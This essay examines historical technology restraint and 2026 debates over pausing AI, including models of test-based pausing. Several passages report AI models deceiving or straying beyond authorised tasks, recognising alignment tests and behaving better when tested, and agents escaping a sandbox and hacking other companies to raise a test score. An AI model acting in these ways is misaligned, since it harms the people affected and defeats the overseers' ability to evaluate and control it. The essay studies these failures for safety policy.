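No treaty against superintelligence has been in force, so hopes and fears about one rest mostly on argument. But people have held back other technologies, in some cases long enough ago that we can tell whether the restraint lasted and what was lost because of it.

### How often people hold back

Grace mocks people who think they might build a godlike machine but consider it delusional to try to coordinate many people to stop one. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has compiled a long list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, many of which had looked inevitable. Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.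 Restraint can also be a mistake. For centuries, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Nuclear history provides the closest thing to a base rate for restraint. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. About ten countries have built a bomb, so roughly 70 percent of the programmes ended without one. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they rarely hear about weapons that were never built, and because they tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

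Maas's list has the opposite bias, since he went looking for restraint. Some of the projects ended because of high costs or bureaucratic infighting, so they are little evidence of whether governments will give up something valuable that works. Maas presents the list as work in progress and doesn't conclude that restraining AI would be easy or wise.

The 70 percent figure is also a rate per country, so it can be high even if the technology still gets built, as nuclear weapons were. If five projects could build superintelligence and each had an independent 70 percent chance of giving up, the chance that all five would give up would be only 17 percent. Real decisions influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

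### Seven months without gene splicing

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some of the experiments would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Others would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg's group feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease.

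As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as the feared dangers did not appear.

The moratorium did little harm, but the guidelines had some odd effects. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to Porton Down, a British military site, for strict enough containment. Its rivals at the company Genentech assembled the gene from chemicals, which largely freed them from the restrictions, and they produced human insulin first. American regulators approved it for patients in 1982.

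This case comes closest to the restraint Carlsmith favours, a short stop followed by approval in stages. It was also unusually easy, because few laboratories could do the experiments, hardly anyone was making money from them, and the people asking for the pause were the ones who would have to stop work. Berg wrote in 2008 that newer scientific disputes were harder to settle this way because economic self-interest often complicated them. No one can tell whether the pause prevented a disaster, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg's group had feared.

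### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, hiding much of the work inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation and employed tens of thousands of people.

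The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to catch the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* compares this case with secret research on better AI algorithms.

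The United States kept its word while its rival built a huge arsenal, which is the outcome opponents of restraint fear. Yet it suffered little harm. American planners had doubted that the weapons had much military use, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that kept a promise not to build superintelligence while its rival broke the same promise might suffer more. The convention may still have discouraged other countries from starting programmes, but nobody can measure how much.

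Rivals have sometimes accepted inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases. This counts against the prediction in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that states would be reluctant to open their advanced software and hardware to foreign inspection. The paper's other main claim is that complying governments could not enforce a pause on a powerful government, even if they caught it cheating. The treaty supports that claim, because the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, failed to make it stop, and left the treaty in 2019.

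### What giving up nuclear power cost

The biggest known costs come from restraint on technologies that were already useful. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, and it shut the last three in 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) used hourly data to estimate how power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap, and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The paper put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, far above even the largest estimates of what Germany saved by avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

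On deaths alone, the closures would have been justified only if the reactors had been expected to kill at least 1,100 people a year on average. United Nations agencies estimated that the Chernobyl accident could eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Germany would have needed to expect an accident that bad about every four years, or every 15 years based on a higher estimate of 16,000 deaths across Europe.

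The number of deaths worldwide from building fewer reactors is much harder to estimate. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. In *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), Lang estimated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million more by 2015 if countries had kept building reactors at the accelerating pace of the early years. But rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity also stopped construction, so fear of accidents can't account for all of those deaths.

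The German case is good evidence that people can overlook the danger of whatever they use instead, much as supporters of a pause can overlook state risk, but it doesn't show that restraint on AI would be equally mistaken. The worst nuclear accident so far killed thousands of people, and nobody expects a reactor to kill everyone. A one-in-a-thousand chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. That is close to Lang's highest estimate of the deaths from decades of lost nuclear power.

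### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but opposition to modified crops and slow approvals helped keep it off farms for two decades. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

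*The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that a decade's delay in introducing Golden Rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed the rice was available from the early 2000s. *Disembedding Grain* (Stone and Glover, 2017) argues that it wasn't ready, because breeders were still struggling to get good yields from it. If that is right, opponents of the crop caused only part of the loss.

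Estimates of what people lose by waiting for superintelligence have the same weakness on a larger scale. Bostrom's figures assume that a successful launch would soon cure ageing. If the cures would take 20 years of trials after launch, people who die in the first years of a pause lose much less by it, because most of them would have died before the cures arrived even without a pause.

### The 2023 call for a pause

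In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded his own AI company the same year. Few supporters wanted exactly what the letter asked for, and the organisers of an online debate on pausing AI couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause.

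The letter did get some politicians' attention. In April 2023, a group of European Parliament members working on the EU's AI Act called for a world summit on AI. They disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist statements but accepted its core message. Britain held the first such summit that November and set up its AI safety institute. Bostrom lists such side effects as a possible benefit of failed calls for a pause, because those calls can make funding safety research look like a moderate alternative. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed governments, so much of this might have happened without the letter.

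The evidence of harm is no stronger. Amodei argues that some of the least sensible voices rose to prominence in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable by demanding extreme action without evidence to justify it. He writes that the issue then became polarised, and that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions. He doesn't single out the letter. The timing fits his account, since California's governor vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill in 2024 and President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. But industry lobbying, an election and fear of China could each explain much of that.

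Public opinion fits his account less well. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in summer 2023. It was still 50 percent in 2025, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. California also passed a narrower safety law, Senate Bill 53, a year after the veto. If there was a backlash, it was mostly among politicians and investors, and it had faded enough by July 2026 for more than a thousand employees of AI companies to ask the US government to help pace development.

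### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

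OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The company doesn't seem to have lost its position because of the delay, since it still shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October, when GPT-6.1 was due.

So a leading company can hold back a product for safety reasons without a law or a treaty, and without a rival pulling far ahead. But this was a mild form of restraint, because OpenAI kept one model from its customers for only weeks and carried on developing others. Halting training for a year would be a much harder decision. OpenAI also delayed the release because its tests had found a problem, so the same process would give no protection against a model that behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested.

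### How a campaign can backfire

A campaign for restraint can do political damage even if it never produces a pause. Several of the possible harms Bostrom lists come from the campaign itself, and Carlsmith shares his worry that it could cause backlash and polarisation without improving safety. Some of these harms have occurred in other fields or have begun to appear in AI, while others are still guesses.

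Badly designed regulation is the best-documented way that restraint has done harm. In 1979, the US Food and Drug Administration barred material from group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat and rheumatic heart disease, from certain vaccines. The rule was aimed at a group of old products, but it stayed in force until 2005, when the agency removed it because it was obsolete and was perceived as an obstacle to new vaccines. A widely cited estimate from that year put deaths from the bacterium at about 500,000 a year. Nobody knows how many deaths the rule caused, because it is unclear when a working vaccine would have arrived without it. For AI, Bostrom fears "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms instead of reducing the real risks. He thinks a rule that allows development once a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that officials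 would struggle to define the standards precisely.

There is some evidence that acting too early can damage credibility. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model, warning that people could use it to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers mocked the decision, and the company released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The 2023 letter fits another of Bostrom's warnings, because nobody paused and no catastrophe followed. Neither episode stopped companies from taking later warnings seriously, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 shows. The damage from a false alarm may fade once systems become more powerful.

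Opponents of early pauses also point to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general language models to study and made little progress. The comparison is weak, since the field was tiny and nobody had paused AI development, but it gives some support to Bostrom's advice to pause late.

In 2025, technology investors and executives launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws in the United States. Campaigners for a pause probably didn't cause this, because companies usually fight rules that would cost them money. There is little evidence of extremism among campaigners, though OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from someone who had been involved in a protest group.

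The claim that a pause would push AI work into the military is mostly conjecture. Governments exempt their armed forces from AI rules, as the European Union did in its AI Act, but no country has imposed a pause that would show whether researchers and money move to exempt military work. Carlsmith notes that whether such a shift would be harmful depends on how competent and well-intentioned one thinks governments are compared with AI companies. Many people would find it natural for governments to have more influence over such a powerful technology.

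Two other items on Bostrom's list are equally untested. The first is that calls for a pause could alert governments to AI's strategic importance and so intensify the race. Carlsmith has a related worry that people discussing alignment often assume a lead in AI would bring permanent military supremacy. He thinks such talk could do harm if it is misleading, and perhaps even if it is accurate. The second is that a pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. A critic of the list answers that the economy prospered before advanced AI existed, which is true but doesn't tell us what would happen to an economy that had already borrowed and built in the expectation that AI would keep advancing.

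The same critic objects that several of these harms come from failed pauses and so are no argument against a successful one. But nobody can guarantee that a pause will succeed, so the political damage from a failed campaign counts as a harm of attempting restraint, though a few years of lost credibility will rarely ruin a whole future.

### How far the cases carry over

Maas identifies several features that helped countries restrain technologies in the past. The technology often needed a long development programme, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products before it was finished. Often a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. AI lacks the first two features, because companies can sell each new model and many of them are competing to build the next. It also lacks many of the features that helped countries agree to ban weapons. Restraint on AI will therefore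 probably be harder to start and maintain than most of the successes he lists.

AI's value also makes some of these failures less likely to recur. Opponents of Golden Rice faced little political resistance from the poor families who would have benefited, and few Germans knew that coal smoke was killing their neighbours. A needless ban on advanced AI would meet resistance from some of the world's richest companies, its armed forces and a large part of the public. Some bans may last anyway. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* mentions bans involving human genomes that governments may never lift unless they become impossible to enforce. But a pointless ban on AI would take much more effort to sustain than one on a crop.

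The closest precedent depends on which part of AI development a government tries to restrain. Large data centres are expensive and hard to hide, like missiles, which rivals have managed to count. Research on algorithms is more like the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could pass for ordinary science. The Internet Governance Project complains that Anthropic's only answer to such problems is a promise to research and help build "the systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require". That answer is modest, but the countries that signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 had no such systems, and for years they could not prove that the Soviet Union was cheating.

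## Restraint that depends on evidence

A government can build the means to slow AI development, use them if danger signs appear, and lift the restraint when the signs clear. If a pause is never needed, this approach would avoid most of the losses a pause would cause. But someone has to be able to tell, early enough to act, whether one is needed.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose that 10 futures in 100 are dangerous, meaning that AI will cause a catastrophe unless people pause. A pause always prevents the catastrophe, but it also reduces a future's value by a tenth, through delayed benefits and the other harms of restraint, even when it wasn't needed. With these invented numbers, neither policy is better, because never pausing loses the 10 dangerous futures and always pausing loses a tenth of the value of all 100, which is the same amount.

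A perfect test would let people pause only in the 10 dangerous futures and lose a tenth of each, for a total loss of 1. If the test is wrong with probability *e* in both kinds of future, the loss is

10e + 0.1 × 10(1 − e) + 0.1 × 90e = 1 + 18e.

The three terms are the losses from dangers the test misses, from pauses that were needed, and from false alarms. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a milder pause that reduces a future's value by only 2 percent.

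| Policy | Futures lost if a pause costs 10% | Futures lost if a pause costs 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 10 | 10 |
| Always pause | 10 | 2 |
| Pause on an alarm, test never wrong | 1 | 0.2 |
| Pause on an alarm, test wrong 10% of the time | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Pause on an alarm, test wrong 20% of the time | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Pause on an alarm, test wrong 50% of the time | 10 | 6 |

When pausing would lose a lot, the test is worth using as long as it is more accurate than a coin toss. When pausing would lose little, a government should pause whatever the test shows if the test is wrong more than about 16 percent of the time. It could also make the alarm more sensitive, since in this case a missed danger loses far more than a false alarm. A test that missed 5 percent of dangers and raised a false alarm in 40 percent of safe futures would lose 1.4 futures, fewer than always pausing would.

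Tests help least when people are already nearly sure whether AI is dangerous. Suppose pausing loses 10 percent of the future's value and the test is wrong 10 percent of the time. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 90 percent would expect to lose about 17 percent by relying on the test, but only 10 percent by always pausing. Someone who puts it at 1 percent does slightly better by never pausing than by relying on the test.

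Even a fairly good test produces many false alarms when danger is rare. In the original example, a test that is wrong 10 percent of the time goes off in 9 dangerous futures and 9 safe ones, so half of its alarms are false. A government that paused could test again. If the second test's errors were independent of the first's, an all-clear would lower the chance of danger from 50 percent back to 10, and another alarm would raise it to 90.

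### A policy instead of a date

Bostrom adds repeated tests to his staged model. People have a finished system but don't know how dangerous it is. The chance that launching it now would kill everyone could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and they consider all seven equally likely, so their average estimate is 50 percent. Safety research then lowers the true risk, and researchers test the system again each time the risk has fallen by a fifth since the last test. The system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk.

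By the first test, research has brought the average estimate down to 40 percent. People then use the test result to update it by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the possibilities that made the result likely. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Two passes bring it to about 13 percent, compared with 32 percent if nobody had run any tests.

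The solution is a policy for deciding at each moment, based on the results so far, whether to launch or keep waiting, so the launch date is not fixed in advance. A run of passes leads to an early launch, and a run of failures delays it. Under this policy, the system usually launches within a year or two unless it was very risky to begin with.

Bostrom compares this with the best fixed pause for people who start with the same uncertainty and never test. Testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by making the launch safer. The percentage gains look small, partly because he assumes tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

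At the rates in Bostrom's staged pause, the first three tests come after about two, seven and 20 months, and the fourth only after six years, because research has slowed by then. A system that started with an 80 percent risk would pass the first two tests 18 percent of the time, and its risk would still be above 50 percent. Bostrom also points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

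### Speed limits that move

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study what rule a regulator should set when people learn about a technology both by scaling it up, which reveals what it can do, and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up can commit people to something dangerous that they can't undo, while waiting delays the benefits.

In the model, a company chooses how far to scale up the technology at each date and can never scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it captures a large share of the gains or escapes some of the harm. The regulator can use taxes, caps or both. It wants the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the company's knowledge and appetite for risk.

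The best rule is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence, then forbids the company to go further. The company may go slower without penalty, which is safe because a company that likes risk more than society does will hold back only when it has learned something that would make society want to hold back too.

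Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. That matters for governments, which can't bind their successors. The adaptive limit doesn't solve the problem of the swimmer who balks at cold water, because the regulator in the model weighs the future consistently.

They describe restraint now as a way to gain the option to halt later. In hindsight, they think the 2023 call for a pause was premature, since further scaling did no significant harm and taught people a great deal. Gan's risk ceiling requires somebody to measure the danger every month, whereas inspectors can check a speed limit by watching how fast development moves. The regulator still has to judge the danger to set the speed limit, and the theorem doesn't show how. The model also includes only one company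 and no foreign rival.

### The proposals of 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on July 28, 2026, asks the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers, all employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI down if necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, endorses the request and stresses that it doesn't call for changing the pace now. People who disagree about whether to slow down could therefore sign the same letter. But the request doesn't specify what evidence would justify using the tools.

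In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he thinks developers must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's. The government could block training it considered too risky. The law would also limit how fast AI systems can be used to improve their successors.

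Under that limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this could grow. The wait covers only research on making models more capable, so safety researchers can use a new model immediately. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

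The waits would add up over several generations of models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working with their older models during the waits. Even so, the longer waits could use up most of the American lead over China unless China slowed down too.

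A wait of fixed length is still only a short pause repeated at each step. If the evaluators had the power to block training, their findings could extend the wait, which would make it restraint that depends on evidence. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Too self-serving or too weak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that serve it, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had met similar suspicion in June, when it warned that self-improving AI could arrive before most institutions were ready. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could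 soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, sceptics see such warnings as a business strategy that invites regulation while the company keeps racing.

The charge has some merit. Large companies can afford audits and resident inspectors more easily than start-ups can, and a company that helps design the tests will know how to pass them. But the waiting period would restrict whichever company has the strongest model, which is often Anthropic, and give its competitors time to catch up. The company's interest in the rules is a good reason for someone else to write the tests, but it is weak evidence about whether a waiting period would make anyone safer.

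People who want a full halt have the opposite complaint. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop, and he first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed that figure to 85.

Slowing down protects a driver who can see further than the distance needed to stop. The dispute over AI is therefore about how far ahead tests can detect danger and how quickly everyone could stop after that. Someone who thinks the tests detect almost nothing, or that signs of danger have already appeared, has good reason to prefer a halt.

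### Models that suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested, the test will miss the danger it is meant to detect.

Bostrom's model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a system that would otherwise fail a test recognises nine times in ten that it is being tested, and then passes. The average estimate of the risk before the first test is again 40 percent. A pass now lowers it only to 39 percent, instead of 24. A failure still raises it to 64, because a safe system is still just as unlikely to fail. So a government could still rely on bad results to impose restraint, but it would have little basis for lifting restraint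 when the results were good.

More tests would not help much if the model recognised them all in the same way. Evidence from outside formal tests would be more useful. For example, embedded evaluators could examine records of how a model behaves in ordinary work, or auditors could take readings of its internal activity. Anthropic's auditors already take such readings, though nobody has shown that the readings would expose a system capable of hiding its aims from the auditors.

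### Alarms that come too late

OpenAI has already paused training because its AI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The company disclosed the incident on July 21, 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

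This is encouraging evidence that a company will react to a scare even when no law requires it to. But the scare was the escape itself, and OpenAI could respond only because its agents were too weak to do lasting harm. If a superintelligence escaped, it might be too late to pause.

Governments would need more warning than companies. In Gan's main scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of full-speed development. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives countries 120 days just to move their chips to registered sites. If governments started moving chips only when those three months began, the most dangerous period would be over before they finished.

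The tools therefore have to exist before the warning, and the warning has to be based on something that happens before the harm. One candidate is the share of AI research that AI systems do. At Anthropic, the average engineer now ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, though more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. A compulsory wait after every major advance avoids part of the problem, because it starts whether or not anybody has noticed a danger.

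### Brakes that stay on

A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and set a standard that no system will meet for decades. Officials have an incentive to do this, since the public will blame them for approving a disaster but may never notice the benefits they delayed.

Suppose the rule allows a launch only when transition risk is below 0.1 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the wait is about 50 years. With a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity still has about a 95 percent chance of a good future, which is close to the highest chance possible. With a state risk of 1 percent a year, the chance falls to about 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for launching at once. A standard that looks cautious could therefore be much more dangerous than no standard. A better rule would weigh the benefit of waiting another year against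 the risk, and would loosen if other dangers grew.

The power to restrain AI development can do harm even if nobody ever uses it for that purpose. A government that can halt any training run could threaten a company that displeased it, so the danger of concentrated power begins when officials gain the authority. In the first example, pausing based on a test that is wrong 10 percent of the time saves 7.2 futures in 100 compared with never pausing, but only 1.8 if the test is wrong 40 percent of the time. If the mere existence of this power spoiled 2 futures in 100, creating it would be well worthwhile with the better test but not with the worse one.

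Some preparations carry much less of this risk than others. Inspectors who can only report what they find have less power than an agency that can shut down a data centre, and a government could set up the inspections years before it created the agency. But it would then need time to create the agency after an alarm.

### Lifting restraint while risk remains

Carlsmith thinks people should try hard to become able to restrain AI when safety requires it, and that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference. He asks those who dismiss the danger what would change their minds, and what they would then think of restraint. Supporters of restraint should likewise consider what evidence would persuade them to lift it.

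Carlsmith accepts that such evidence could tip the balance against the kinds of restraint actually available, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. Suppose that during a pause the transition risk has fallen to 6 percent, and research still removes a tenth of it each year. Another year would lower it by 0.6 percentage points. If the pause has become so hard to enforce that war, tyranny and the other dangers of waiting add up to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, governments should lift the pause, despite a 6 percent chance that the launch ends in disaster. When the transition risk was 12 percent, they should have kept waiting, because a year of research removed 1.2 points.
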